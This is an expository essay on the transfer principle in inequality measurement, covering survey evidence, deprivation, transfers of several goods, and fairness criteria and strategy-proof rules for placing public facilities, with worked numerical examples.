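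This is a good reason to take a group's agreement more seriously than a quick answer to a questionnaire. But the veil hides only a participant's place in the distribution, and a group can share a prejudice that nobody in it questions. Frohlich and Oppenheimer accept that experiments can only approximate the ideal conditions.

### Replies to respondents who reject the principle

Misunderstanding does not explain the pattern of people's answers, although both the Warsaw interviews and the French checks provide good evidence that some people misunderstood the questions. In the full French sample, people accepted transfers from the richest to the poorest 45% of the time and transfers involving neither the richest nor the poorest 32% of the time, a difference of 13 percentage points. Among those who passed every check, the difference was 27 points. If confusion had caused the difference, removing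 the people most likely to be confused should have reduced it.

Another reply is that the surveys should have asked respondents which distribution was better, rather than which was less unequal. If the numbers measure well-being, a prioritarian can hold that (1, 3, 6, 6) is better than (1, 3, 5, 7) because the gain goes to someone worse off than the giver, without having an opinion about whether inequality has fallen. This reply seems largely right. The answers are therefore a more direct challenge to inequality indices than to social welfare functions, and it is risky to infer a respondent's social welfare function from judgements about inequality alone.

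The defender can also look for inconsistency. Most careful respondents accept the change from (1, 3, 5, 7) to (2, 3, 5, 6), where the richest person gives to the poorest. A series of smaller transfers leads to the same result:

1. The fourth person gives one unit to the third: (1, 3, 6, 6).
2. The third gives one to the second: (1, 4, 5, 6).
3. The second gives one to the first: (2, 3, 5, 6).

Someone with a transitive ranking who thinks the whole change is an improvement must think that at least one of the three steps is an improvement. They can still reject one of the steps. With the weights 4, 2, 3 and 1, the steps change W by +2, −1 and +2. Such a person therefore cannot reject every transfer between neighbours, but does not have to accept the transfer principle.

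Finally, the defender may say that no poll can settle a moral question. How good this answer is depends on what the measure is for. Jancewicz argues that policymakers care about inequality mainly because citizens do, so citizens' ideas of inequality should matter when experts choose an index. A statistical office that reports a rise in "inequality" has a problem if most readers would not use the word that way. But a planner who uses a formula to decide who receives care owes people a justification, and Adler's argument about the strength of competing claims may be a good one even if few respondents have thought of it.

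Respondents may also change their minds after hearing the arguments. When Jancewicz pointed out to interviewees that their verbal and numerical answers conflicted, they reluctantly either withdrew their support for the principle or changed their numerical answer. A theorist therefore cannot dismiss the numerical answer as a slip from a considered view expressed in the verbal one.

### When people resent having less than others

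The economist Oded Stark objects for a different reason, arguing that a transfer from a richer to a poorer person can lower welfare when people resent having a low relative income. This claim is about well-being, so it does not depend on how people use the word "inequality".

If everyone compares themselves with all richer people, and each unit of every gap lowers their well-being by the same amount, total resentment is proportional to the sum of all pairwise gaps. Every Pigou–Dalton transfer reduces this sum, so in this simple case resentment is another reason to favour the transfer. A transfer would be harmful only under a further assumption, such as that people change how much they work in response or compare themselves only with people around them.

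To illustrate the second possibility, suppose that the people with incomes of 1 and 3 live in one town, the people with 5 and 7 live in another, and everyone compares incomes only within their own town. Each person's well-being is their income minus half the gap to their richer neighbour, if they have one. The person with 5 gives one unit to the person with 3.

| | Incomes | Well-being | Total well-being |
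|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 3, 5, 7) | (0, 3, 4, 7) | 14 |
| After | (1, 4, 4, 7) | (−0.5, 4, 2.5, 7) | 13 |

The gap has widened in both towns. The poorest person has lost half a unit of well-being without giving anything up, and the giver has lost 1.5 units so that the receiver could gain 1. A planner who maximises total well-being would refuse the transfer.

This is an objection to the transfer principle for income, but not to the principle for well-being. The change from (0, 3, 4, 7) to (−0.5, 4, 2.5, 7) is not a Pigou–Dalton transfer of well-being, because the total falls and someone outside the transfer loses. A person can therefore accept the principle for well-being and reject this transfer of money.

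Before using deprivation to measure how bad a distribution is, a planner also has to decide whether envy should count. If it does, a raise for the richest person in a large town can lower total well-being even though nobody's income has fallen, and the planner would have a reason to prevent it. Rawls excluded envy from the original position by assuming that the parties do not feel it. Magdalou and Moyes (2008), in *Social Welfare, Inequality and Deprivation*, extend the deprivation ordering to distributions with different totals but deliberately leave open whether envy and self-contentment should have any ethical weight.

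## Transfers of several goods between people with different tastes

Pigou and Dalton stated the transfer principle for income, while Adler and Sakamoto apply it to well-being. Planners often apply it to resources such as land, water or hours of care, which people value differently. Whether a planner applies it to resources or to well-being doesn't matter if there is only one good and people are otherwise alike, because whoever has more of the good is also better off, but it can matter a great deal when there are two goods.

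### Equalising one good at a time

Suppose A and B hold food and fuel. A thinks a unit of food is worth two units of fuel, while B thinks a unit of fuel is worth two units of food. The score 2 × food + fuel describes A's tastes, and food + 2 × fuel describes B's. For now, each score only ranks bundles by that person's preferences, so A's score can't be meaningfully compared with B's.

Let A have 9 units of food and 1 of fuel, written (9, 1), and let B have (1, 9). Each scores 19. A planner who applies the transfer principle to each good separately would move 4 units of food to B and 4 of fuel to A. Both people would then have equal amounts of each good, (5, 5), but both would be worse off, with a score of 15.

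Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, examine a narrower condition. It covers a transfer only if the giver starts with at least as much of every good as the receiver and more of at least one, and ends with no less of any good than the receiver. The total of each good must stay fixed. The condition does not cover the exchange above, because neither A nor B has more of both goods. It still conflicts with people's preferences, even though it seems hard to object to.

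### Four allocations that form a cycle

The table uses the same tastes as before.

| Allocation | A's bundle | B's bundle | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (8, 1) | (10, 7) | 17 | 24 |
| Q | (9, 4) | (9, 4) | 22 | 17 |
| R | (6, 11) | (0, 9) | 23 | 18 |
| S | (3, 10) | (3, 10) | 16 | 23 |

1. In P, B has more food and more fuel than A. If B gives A 1 unit of food and 3 of fuel, the result is Q, so Q is at least as good as P.
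2. A and B both prefer R to Q, so by weak Pareto R is better than Q.
3. In R, A has more of both goods. If A gives B 3 units of food and 1 of fuel, the result is S, so S is at least as good as R.
4. A and B both prefer P to S, so P is better than S.

Together these steps make P better than S, S at least as good as R, R better than Q, and Q at least as good as P. No transitive ranking can satisfy all four.

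The contradiction arises because A and B have different tastes. If B shared A's tastes, B would score R at 9 and Q at 22, and step 2 would fail. When everyone has the same tastes, a planner can often satisfy both conditions by adding up a shared score that is concave in each good. But Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove that bundles like these exist whenever two people's preferences differ at all. Considering only small reforms does not avoid the problem, because the bundles can lie close together.

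It also does not help to apply one condition first and use the other only for pairs that the first does not rank. Weak Pareto does not rank P against Q or R against S, and the transfer condition does not rank P against S or Q against R, so the same four rankings follow whichever condition is applied first.

The example requires two different stocks, with 18 units of food and 8 of fuel in P and Q, and 6 and 20 in R and S. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that two people sharing a fixed stock cannot produce a cycle, but three can. Suppose a third person, C, values both goods equally and holds the rest of a stock of 40 units of each. C then has (22, 32) in P and (34, 20) in R, for a score of 54 in both. After each of the transfers in steps 1 and 3, C also gives A 0.2 units of both goods, which counts as an improvement under the condition because C has more of both goods than A. C's score falls to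 53.6 in the modified Q and S, while A's score is 22.6 in Q and 16.6 in S. All three people still prefer R to Q and P to S.

If the scores did measure comparable well-being, the change from P to Q would take A and B from (17, 24) to (22, 17). The total would fall by 2 and B would become the worse-off person, so the change would not be a Pigou–Dalton transfer of well-being. Leximin, applied to the scores, ranks R first, then P, Q and S, without contradiction. Someone can therefore accept the transfer principle for well-being and reject it for bundles of goods, but they then need a way to compare people's positions.

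### Allowing fewer transfers

In *Two Criteria for Social Decisions*, Fleurbaey (2004) limits the principle to people with identical preferences. If two people have the same tastes and one has more of every good, a transfer that narrows the difference is acceptable. This avoids the contradiction because A and B have different tastes, so the restricted principle covers neither of their transfers. However, it also does not apply to most pairs of people.

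Even this narrow condition can lead to maximin. Suppose two people care only about how many meals they can cook, and each meal takes one unit of food and one unit of fuel. The poorer person has 2 units of each and the richer person has 10 of each. The richer person gives away 3 units of food and 0.1 of fuel, keeping 7 units of food and 9.9 of fuel. The poorer person now has 5 units of food and 2.1 of fuel. The richer person loses 3 meals and the poorer person gains 0.1. If the gift included the same amount of food but only 0.001 units of fuel, the poorer person would gain 0.001 meals and the richer person would still lose 3.

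A planner who measures each person's position in meals and approves every such transfer must therefore accept any ratio of loss to gain. Atkinson's formula with ε = 2 rejects the transfer with 0.1 units of fuel. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2011), in *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, take such results as a reason to give the worst-off absolute priority.

Bosmans, Decancq and Ooghe (2018), in *Who's afraid of aggregating money metrics?*, instead question whether every transfer from richer to poorer is an improvement. The original stock was enough to cook 12 meals, but after the transfer the two people can cook only 9.1, because one has uncooked food and the other has spare fuel. A planner who approves the transfer accepts a large waste for a small gain in equality. Bosmans et al. require approval only for transfers that change neither the total stock nor the smallest stocks that could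 give everyone their current level of satisfaction. A gift of 3 units of food and 3 of fuel meets this test, since the total remains 12 meals.

Under their axioms, the planner must measure each person's position by money-metric utility, the lowest income that would make the person as well off as they are now at chosen reference prices. Any continuous, strictly increasing and Schur-concave function of these incomes is then acceptable, so maximin is no longer the only option. However, the planner has to choose the reference prices, and a different choice can change who counts as poorer. This approach seems a better response to the cooking example than absolute priority, because the objection to the transfer in that example is that it is wasteful.

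*A Fairness Justification of Utilitarianism* offers another alternative to maximin, a criterion that keeps the transfer principle for people with the same preferences but adds up indices of well-being based on those preferences. Fleurbaey and Maniquet accept that suitable indices can exist, but consider them difficult to construct and think they require a great deal of information.

### Equivalent shares of a reference bundle

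A planner can also convert each person's bundle into an amount of one standard bundle. Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed asking what fraction of the whole stock a person would consider as good as their own bundle. If the stock is (18, 8), A would score it at 44 and B would score it at 34, so a bundle is worth half the stock to A if A scores it at 22, and to B if B scores it at 17. Maximin then ranks allocations by the lowest of these fractions.

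The next table gives A's share followed by B's for two reference bundles.

| Allocation | Reference (18, 8) | Reference (6, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.39, 0.71 | 0.53, 0.52 |
| Q | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69, 0.37 |
| R | 0.52, 0.53 | 0.72, 0.39 |
| S | 0.36, 0.68 | 0.50, 0.50 |

With either reference, P ranks above S and R above Q, in line with the unanimous preferences. With (18, 8), only the transfer from P to Q is an improvement, and with (6, 20), only the one from R to S is. No fixed reference can make both transfers improvements, because that would restore the cycle.

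Choosing the reference therefore involves a value judgement. Fleurbaey and Maniquet also acknowledge the surprising result that the person ranked as better off may have less of everything. With reference (6, 20), A's share is 0.59 with the bundle (8, 3), while B's is only 0.37 with (9, 4). B has more food and more fuel but cares mainly about fuel, of which the reference stock has plenty and B has little. Anyone who thinks that having more of everything always makes one person better off than another must reject this way of comparing people.

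### Overriding preferences

The remaining option is to keep the transfer condition for bundles and give less weight to what people prefer. For example, a planner could score each person's bundle with the same formula, √food + √fuel, and add up the scores. The totals are 9.64 for P, 10 for Q, 8.77 for R and 9.79 for S. Both transfers count as improvements and the ranking is consistent, but the planner would choose S over P even though A and B both prefer P.

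Fleurbaey and Trannoy think this approach can be appropriate where preferences are unknown or should not count. In countries with no market for postgraduate education, it is hard to learn how people value such education against other goods. A black market in kidneys shows what poor people will accept and what rich people will pay, but the two economists doubt that a welfare analysis should use that information. For food and fuel, however, there seems little reason to overrule a preference that everyone shares.

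Sprumont (2012), in *Resource egalitarianism with a dash of efficiency*, uses a weaker form of respect for preferences called Consensus, under which one allocation is better than another if everyone thinks that every person's bundle, not just their own, is better in it. A and B both prefer their own bundles in P to those in S, but B would score A's bundle at 10 in P and 23 in S. Consensus therefore does not require P to rank above S, and the cycle does not arise. Sprumont shows that Consensus is compatible with reducing the advantage of people who have more of everything, and derives a family of leximin rankings for several goods. The planner may still choose an allocation even when everyone prefers their own bundle in another.

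### Attributes that cannot be transferred

Health and ability affect well-being, but a planner cannot transfer them between people. Bosmans, Lauwers and Ooghe (2006), in *A consistent multidimensional Pigou-Dalton transfer principle*, therefore allow transfers only of attributes such as income. Suppose one person has an income of 70 and a health level of 50, and another has an income of 120 and a health level of 30. Which of them should give income to the other depends on who is better off overall.

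To decide, the planner can ask whether a society in which everyone has (70, 50) would be better or worse than one in which everyone has (120, 30). The answer ranks the two bundles by well-being, and the principle then opposes transfers of income to anyone who is already at least as well off. When the planner adds up a common score for each person, this requirement, together with monotonicity and anonymity, leads to

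W = Σ φ(yᵢ + ψ(hᵢ)),

where yᵢ is income, hᵢ is health, φ is increasing and strictly concave, and ψ converts health into an amount of income. If each unit of health is worth 2 units of income, the two people have adjusted incomes of 170 and 180, and the second should give to the first. If it is worth 3, the figures are 220 and 210, and the first should give to the second.

The formula adds a fixed amount for health because an extra unit of income must matter equally to two people who are equally well off. Suppose instead that an ill person needs twice as much income as a healthy one to reach the same well-being. An ill person with 200 and a healthy person with 100 are then equally well off, but moving one unit of income from the ill person to the healthy one lowers the ill person's well-being by half a unit and raises the healthy person's by a whole unit. A planner who adds up concave scores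 would approve a small transfer of this kind, even though it makes two equally well-off people unequal. The fixed amount prevents this, but it also means that a given illness counts for the same sum of money whether the patient is rich or poor, which is implausible for many illnesses.

Faure and Gravel (2017), in *Equality among Unequals*, avoid putting a money value on health. They approve a transfer of income only if the giver is richer than the receiver and has at least as good a health status. A healthy person with 100 may give 10 to an ill person with 60, but the condition does not apply if the healthy person has 60 and the ill one has 100. For distributions with the same total income and the same people in each health category, they prove that three comparisons agree:

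- A series of such transfers leads from one distribution to the other.
- Total well-being is at least as high for every common utility function in which extra income matters less to people who are richer or healthier.
- The total amount by which people fall short of the poverty line is no larger, for every set of poverty lines that is at least as high for people in worse health.

An analyst can check the poverty comparison directly. With a poverty line of 80 for healthy people and 100 for ill people, the transfer of 10 lowers the total shortfall from 40 to 30. However, the comparison must hold for every pair of lines, so many distributions remain unranked. Faure and Gravel (2021) add an equivalent test that resembles Lorenz dominance.

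### Equal amounts and unequal needs

Suppose a healthy person and a disabled person share an income of 100, and the disabled person must spend 40 on equipment and help. If each receives 50, they have 50 and 10 left after these costs. If well-being depends on what is left, the transfer principle for well-being favours moving another 20 to the disabled person. The healthy person then has 30 and the disabled person 70, which leaves both with 30 after costs. Moving the 20 back to equalise their incomes would increase inequality of well-being. Faure and Gravel's condition does not apply to the move from (50, 50) to (30, 70), because it covers transfers only up to the point where incomes are equal.

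Matters are less clear when a disability reduces the benefit of every unit of income. Suppose an income of y gives the healthy person a well-being of 2√y and the disabled person √y. The table shows how several formulas divide the 100 when the planner applies them to well-being.

| Formula | Healthy person's income | Disabled person's income | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 80 | 20 | 17.9, 4.5 | 22.4 |
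| Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | 61 | 39 | 15.7, 6.2 | 21.9 |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 50 | 50 | 14.1, 7.1 | 21.2 |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 39 | 61 | 12.4, 7.8 | 20.3 |
| Leximin | 20 | 80 | 8.9, 8.9 | 17.9 |

Sen objected to the first row, in which the disabled person receives less money because of the disability. His weak equity axiom requires giving more income to a person who is worse off at every level of income, which rules out the first three rows. Every formula except the sum satisfies the strict transfer principle for well-being. The principle does not rank these divisions, because their totals of well-being differ, and the equal division is just the result of setting ε to 1. A planner who wants to give the disabled person more than half must therefore justify giving stronger priority to the worse-off. If the planner uses distance from a clinic as a proxy for well-being, they must also ask whether a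 kilometre is equally hard for everyone to travel.

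## Placing one facility: least total distance, least maximum distance and equal distances

Suppose ten people along a straight road share one clinic. Six live at kilometre 0, three at kilometre 1 and one at kilometre 10. If a kilometre is equally hard for everyone to travel, the person with the longest journey is worst off. A planner choosing where to put the clinic could minimise the total distance, the greatest distance or the inequality of distances, and these aims can lead to three very different points on the road.

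### Ten people on one road

The median location minimises total distance. Here it is kilometre 0, where the total is 13 kilometres. If the clinic moves right, it moves away from six people and towards four, and beyond kilometre 1 it moves away from nine and towards one, so the total rises. The centre location minimises the greatest distance. It is kilometre 5, halfway between the two ends, because any other site is more than 5 kilometres from one of them.

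| Site | Total distance | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (median) | 13 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 (centre) | 47 | 5 |

Moving the clinic from the median to the centre shortens one person's distance by 5 kilometres and adds a combined 39 kilometres to the distances of the other nine. The transfer principle does not rank the two sites, because their total distances differ.

Adding strong Pareto narrows the choice slightly. Ogryczak (2000), in *Inequality measures and equitable approaches to location problems*, combines the two conditions by comparing sites on the longest journey, the sum of the two longest, the sum of the three longest, and so on. One site is better than another if none of its sums is larger and at least one is smaller. The sums begin 10, 11, 12 for the median and 5, 10, 15 for the centre, so neither site is better.

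The comparison rules out every site to the right of the centre. At 6, for example, all the sums are larger than at 5, even though the person at 10 would like the clinic there. It cannot rank any two sites between 0 and 5, because moving the clinic right shortens the longest journey but lengthens the total distance. A planner who accepts both conditions must still decide how much further nine people should travel to shorten the tenth person's journey.

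Payments between residents can sometimes remove the conflict. Suppose each kilometre costs a resident one unit of money and the clinic is at 0. The six people at 0 pay 1.3 each, the three at 1 pay 0.3 each, and the person at 10 receives the total of 8.7. Everyone then bears a cost of 1.3, compared with 4 or 5 if the clinic were at the centre. *Equity Maximizing Facility Location Schemes* (Berman and Kaplan, 1990) shows that the distance-minimising site remains optimal when a simple scheme of taxes or side payments equalises benefits in this way. But a health authority usually has no power to levy the tax, and money does little to compensate someone whose ambulance arrives too late.

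### How the centre became the "Rawls" location

S. L. Hakimi analysed the medians and centres of networks in a 1964 paper on where to put switching centres, seven years before Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* appeared. In *Outcomes of voting and planning: Condorcet, Weber and Rawls locations* (1981), Hansen and Thisse call the median the Weber location, after the economist Alfred Weber, and the centre the Rawls location. A Condorcet location is a site that no other site can defeat in a majority vote.

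Yamaguchi (2011), in *Essays on Collective Choice of Locations of Public Facilities*, summarises earlier proofs that on a network without loops, the sites that win majority votes are exactly the medians. The winning site need not be the centre, but on any network its greatest distance is at most a fixed multiple of the centre's. On the road, the six people at 0 can outvote everyone else, so 0 wins, and its greatest distance is twice the centre's.

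Requiring unanimity instead of a majority leads towards the centre. In Yamaguchi's model, residents of a network without loops take turns proposing a site until everybody accepts one, and the agreed site approaches the centre as they become more patient. The person at 10, whom a majority can ignore, has a veto under this rule. The centre can therefore also be justified as the result of equal power to block, without any special concern for the worst-off.

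In *From the median to the generalized center*, Hansen, Labbé and Thisse (1991) object that minimising total distance favours people in large population centres over people who live far apart. Placing the facility at the centre, the point that minimises the maximum distance, makes the worst-off client as well-off as possible, but they acknowledge that it can greatly increase total distance.

Marsh and Schilling (1994), in *Equity measurement in facility location analysis*, collected twenty measures of equity and found no consensus on which was best. They described the centre as the earliest and most frequently used. Most of the alternatives, such as the variance and the Gini coefficient, came from statistics or the study of incomes.

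The choice of objective can change which sites are selected. In *Exploring similarities in discrete facility location models with equality measures*, Barbati and Bruno generated 100 random problems, each with ten residents, ten possible sites and two facilities to place. Minimising the greatest distance and minimising the Gini coefficient of distances led to the same pair of sites in 15 problems. Minimising the Gini coefficient and minimising the coefficient of variation, which both satisfy the strict transfer principle, led to the same pair in 62.

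### Equal distances from a remote site

Erkut (1993), in *Inequality measures for location problems*, tried to use axioms to narrow the list of inequality measures. Only two of the measures he considered satisfied the axioms, and those two did not always lead to the same site. The usual criteria in this literature are the transfer principle, applied to distances, and scale invariance, which means that doubling all distances does not change the ranking. The Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation satisfy both.

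Erkut's main objection, which Ogryczak repeats, is that any index that divides by the mean improves as the facility moves away from everybody, because the journeys become more similar relative to their length. In the next table, the road extends to kilometre 100 and the clinic is at the far end.

| Site | Total distance | Greatest distance | Gini of distances | Variance of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
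| 0 | 13 | 10 | 0.808 | 8.61 |
| 5 | 47 | 5 | 0.045 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 987 | 100 | 0.011 | 8.61 |

By the Gini coefficient, the site at kilometre 100 is the fairest of the three, although nobody lives within 89 kilometres of it. Every site beyond about kilometre 25 has a lower Gini coefficient than the centre. Once the clinic is past the last house, moving it further away adds the same distance to every journey. The differences between people's journeys stay the same while the mean grows, so the coefficient falls.

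The same arithmetic is less worrying for incomes, because giving everyone an extra 100 units lowers the Gini coefficient but makes everyone better off, whereas adding 100 to every distance makes everyone worse off. The transfer principle does not rule out the move from 5 to 100, because it only compares distributions with the same total and the move adds 940 kilometres. Minimising the greatest distance avoids the problem, because the move raises that distance from 5 to 100. Equalising drivers' workloads has a similar flaw, because planners can even out the work by lengthening the shorter routes.

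An index that does not divide by the mean does not favour remote sites, but it may not penalise them either. The variance is 8.61 both at kilometre 0, where six people live next to the clinic, and at kilometre 100. Hansen and colleagues found that another absolute measure, the greatest distance minus the average, has a related problem. On a network with loops, it can select a distant point that every user likes less than some other site. They therefore allow only Pareto-efficient sites, while other researchers add average distance to the objective.

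Some income indices have a further defect when applied to distances. Atkinson's index with ε = 1 compares the geometric mean with the arithmetic mean. If anyone lives at the facility, that person's distance is 0, so the geometric mean is 0 and the index takes its maximum value of 1, whatever the other distances are. More generally, the index responds most strongly to low values because low incomes belong to the poorest people, whereas short distances belong to the people with the best service.

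Barbati and Piccolo (2016), in *Equality measures properties for location problems*, conclude that most proposed axioms concern only the formula and do not show where it will place a facility. For residents spread evenly over a city, they found that some measures select a site inside the city and others select one outside it. Barbati and Bruno suggest that measures selecting an outside site may suit a waste plant but not ambulances. That seems right, but the case for these measures then depends on people wanting the facility to be far away.

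### Distances or utilities

Walsh (2025), in *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location*, proposes computing the Gini coefficient from utilities instead. Residents and facilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person's utility is one minus the distance to the facility. In a six-person version of Walsh's example, one person lives at 0, four at 1/2 and one at 1. The table compares a site at either end with one in the middle.

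| Site | Distances | Gini of distances | Utilities | Gini of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 0, 1/2 (four people), 1 | 0.278 | 1, 1/2 (four people), 0 | 0.278 |
| Middle | 0 (four people), 1/2 (two people) | 0.667 | 1 (four people), 1/2 (two people) | 0.133 |

The Gini coefficient of distances is lower with the facility at the end of the road, where four people travel 1/2 and one travels the full length, but the coefficient of utilities is lower with it in the middle. The gaps between people are the same in distance and in utility, so the two coefficients differ only in the mean they divide by. Short journeys make the mean distance small and the mean utility large.

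On the road that runs to kilometre 100, utility equals 1 minus the distance divided by 100. Calculating the Gini coefficient from utilities instead of distances reverses the ranking of the two extreme sites. The coefficient is 0.011 with the clinic at 0, 0.002 with it at the centre and 0.808 with it at 100. The remote site scores very poorly, but the values now depend on the road length the planner specifies.

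Walsh's change still does not make the index monotone. Walsh says the middle site minimises the coefficient of utilities in the six-person example, but a site at 1/4 gives 0.104, lower than the 0.133 in the middle. At 1/4, five people travel 1/4 and one travels 3/4, so the total distance is 2 and the greatest is 3/4. In the middle, the total is only 1 and the greatest is 1/2.

Two changes lead from the distances at 1/4 to the distances in the middle:

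1. The person with a journey of 3/4 passes 1/4 of it to someone with a journey of 1/4. Both now travel 1/2, and the transfer principle counts this as an improvement.
2. The other four people's journeys fall from 1/4 to 0, and nobody's journey becomes longer.

Anyone who accepts the strict transfer principle and strong Pareto must therefore rank the middle higher. The coefficient of utilities falls from 0.104 to 0.083 after the transfer, as it should, but then rises to 0.133 because four people have gained and two have not. Restricting the choice to Pareto-efficient sites does not help, because the person at 0 prefers 1/4 to the middle, so both sites are efficient.

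Transforming distance in other ways also changes which transfers count as reducing inequality. *Equity-efficiency bicriteria location with squared Euclidean distances* adds up the gaps between people's squared distances and justifies this measure by the Pigou–Dalton condition. The measure satisfies the condition for squared distances but not for the distances themselves. If four people travel 0, 4, 10 and 10 kilometres, the squared distances are 0, 16, 100 and 100, and the gaps add up to 384. Moving one kilometre from the second person to the first gives distances of 1, 3, 10 and 10, and the sum rises to 388. The measure is suitable only if the burden of a journey grows with the square of its length.

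### When residents can misreport where they live

So far the planner has known where everyone lives. If the planner has to ask, residents may lie to bring the facility closer. On the original road, a planner who aims for the centre puts the clinic midway between the two outermost reported locations. The person at 10 can move the clinic from 5 to 10 by claiming to live at 20. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can shorten their journey by giving a false location.

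The median is strategy-proof. A resident to the right of the median does not move it by claiming to live further right, and claiming to live on the other side can only move it further away. Walsh draws on Hervé Moulin's 1980 characterisation of all the rules for one facility that are strategy-proof, anonymous and Pareto-efficient. Each takes the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed points, which Moulin called phantoms. The rule Walsh names "middle or nearest" puts all the phantoms at 1/2, so the facility goes to 1/2 when people live on both sides of that point, and otherwise to the person nearest it.

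No strategy-proof rule can keep the Gini coefficient of utilities within a fixed multiple of its lowest possible value. Walsh's proof needs only two people:

1. Suppose they live at 0 and 1/2. A site at 1/4 gives them equal utilities and a coefficient of 0. Any multiple of 0 is still 0, so a rule with such a guarantee must choose exactly 1/4.
2. Suppose they live at 0 and 1. By the same reasoning, the rule must choose 1/2.
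3. The person who lives at 1/2 in the first case can therefore report 1 and have the facility at their door instead of 1/4 away.

The argument also works for the variance, the range or any other measure that is zero only under perfect equality. Walsh extends it to more people and more facilities, and it still holds when the site is chosen at random.

Walsh responds by measuring performance as one minus the Gini coefficient. A perfectly equal outcome then has a value of 1 instead of 0, so the ratio between its value and that of an unequal outcome can be bounded. The approximation ratio is the best possible value divided by the value the rule achieves, in the worst case over all places where people might live. A ratio of 1 is perfect. For people at 0 and 1/2, "middle or nearest" chooses 1/2, which gives utilities of 1/2 and 1 and a Gini coefficient of 1/6. The value is therefore 5/6, and the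 ratio for this example is 6/5.

The new standard of comparison makes the guarantee possible, but it does not change anyone's incentives or journeys. Under this standard, a Gini coefficient of 0.01 is almost as good as 0, whereas under the original ratio it was infinitely worse. The new standard is probably more sensible for a planner.

### Ratios for equality and for the worst-off

Walsh's *Approximate Mechanism Design for Facility Location with Multiple Objectives* studies the utility of the worst-off person, which it calls the egalitarian or Rawlsian objective. The table lists the results beside those for the Gini coefficient. The rule in the last row, for three or more people, starts from the leftmost and rightmost residents but never puts a facility within 1/4 of either end of the road unless everyone lives there.

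| Rule | One minus Gini of utilities | Minimum utility | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One facility: median | 2 | no limit | 2 |
| One facility: middle or nearest | about 1.21 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Two facilities: leftmost and rightmost resident | about 1.21 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Two facilities: the same, kept away from the ends | about 1.08 | 1.33 | no limit |

Two of these figures are slightly higher than those in Walsh's 2025 paper. The paper gives 6/5 as the worst case for "middle or nearest", but with three people at 0 and two at 1/2 the ratio is 35/29, or about 1.207. For the last row it gives 15/14, or about 1.07, but with people at 0, 1/4, 3/4 and 1 the ratio is 14/13. These differences hardly affect the comparison. With two people, no rule of Moulin's type can guarantee a ratio below 6/5, so "middle or nearest" is at least close to the best of these rules.

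In the third and fourth columns, the median rule has a ratio of 2 for the greatest distance but no limit for the minimum utility, although both objectives rank all sites identically, since utility is one minus distance. The ratios differ because they depend on where each scale starts. With people at 0 and 1, the median rule may put the facility at 0. The greatest distance is then 1 instead of 1/2, which is twice the best value. The minimum utility is 0 instead of 1/2, so no finite ratio is large enough.

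The two ratios also differ when distances are small. If two people live 0.02 apart and the facility is at one person's home, the greatest distance is 0.02 when it could have been 0.01, again a ratio of 2. The minimum utility is 0.98 when it could have been 0.99, a ratio of 1.01. A planner who cares about people far from any service should therefore pay more attention to the utility ratio, which trivial distances barely affect. Walsh proves that no deterministic strategy-proof rule for one facility can guarantee a utility ratio below 1.5.

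The last row of the table shows that service can be needlessly poor even when the ratio is good. Suppose two people live at 0, one lives at 1 and there are two facilities. Putting one at each end would give everybody a distance of 0. The rule instead puts them at 1/4 and 3/4, so everybody travels 1/4. All utilities are equal and the Gini coefficient is 0, which counts as a perfect result. Erkut's objection that equal service can be worse for everyone applies here on a smaller scale.

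Choosing the location at random helps with one objective and hurts another. A rule from Ariel Procaccia and Moshe Tennenholtz puts the facility at the leftmost resident with probability 1/4, at the rightmost with probability 1/4, and at the midpoint between them with probability 1/2. On the ten-person road, the expected greatest distance is 7.5, which is 1.5 times the best possible. No strategy-proof rule can guarantee a smaller multiple.

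Lying does not help the person at 10. Claiming to live at 12 would bring the facility 1 kilometre closer when the rule picks the midpoint (half the time) and move it 2 kilometres away when the rule picks the rightmost site (a quarter of the time), so the expected gain and loss cancel. But the rule's ratio for expected minimum utility is 2, worse than the 1.5 of "middle or nearest", because half the time it puts the facility at an extreme.

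### Protecting the worst-off group

Guo and Zhou (2026), in *Minimizing Inequity in Facility Location Games*, apply the maximin idea to groups. They use a broader definition by Marsh and Schilling, under which the planner calculates an effect for each group and minimises the largest one. A group's effect is its weight multiplied by either its members' total distance or their greatest distance. The planner knows which groups each resident belongs to but not where the resident lives.

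If everybody is in one group, the total-distance version leads to the median. If each person is a separate group and the weights are equal, it leads to the centre. Intermediate groupings can lead to other sites. On the ten-person road, suppose the six people at 0, the three at 1 and the one at 10 form three groups of equal weight. The largest group total is lowest when the facility is at about kilometre 1.43, where the group of six and the remote person each have a total of 8.57 kilometres. If the planner instead weights each group by one over its size, the totals become average distances, and the best site is the centre at kilometre 5.

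Guo and Zhou say the objective is consistent with Rawls's priority for the most disadvantaged. The version with averages fits that description better, since Rawls compared the prospects of typical members of social classes. Under equal weights, six people who each have a short walk count as badly off as one person whose journey is six times as long. Maximin does not support the judgement that burdens should be added up this way.

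For total distances, their strategy-proof rule scans the road from the left. At each point it counts each group's members on either side and multiplies the counts by the group's weight. It stops at the first point where the largest weighted count on the left, including people at that point, is at least the largest on the right. The largest effect is then at most twice the lowest possible value, and no deterministic strategy-proof rule can guarantee a smaller multiple. In the ten-person example, the rule chooses 0 with either set of weights, and the largest effect is 10. This is about 1.17 times the best value with equal weights and exactly twice the best value with averages.

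With two facilities, placing them at the outermost residents has a ratio of 1 + (n − 2)w for group totals, where w is the largest weight divided by the smallest. For ten people with equal weights, this is 9. For greatest distances, the ratio is 1 + w. With three or more facilities, no deterministic, anonymous and strategy-proof rule has a bounded ratio. On Walsh's utility scale, however, the ratio for minimum utility is at most 2 as long as there is a facility at each outermost resident, because nobody is then more than half the road from a facility.

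A worst-case ratio is a weak test of fairness, even when it is the best possible. Guo and Zhou's rule for one facility also achieves the best possible ratio of 2 for greatest distances, but it uses only the reports of the group with the largest weight, together with phantoms. If the person at 10 forms a group with slightly more weight than the others, the clinic goes to kilometre 10. The other nine people's locations don't affect the choice, and they travel 87 kilometres in total.

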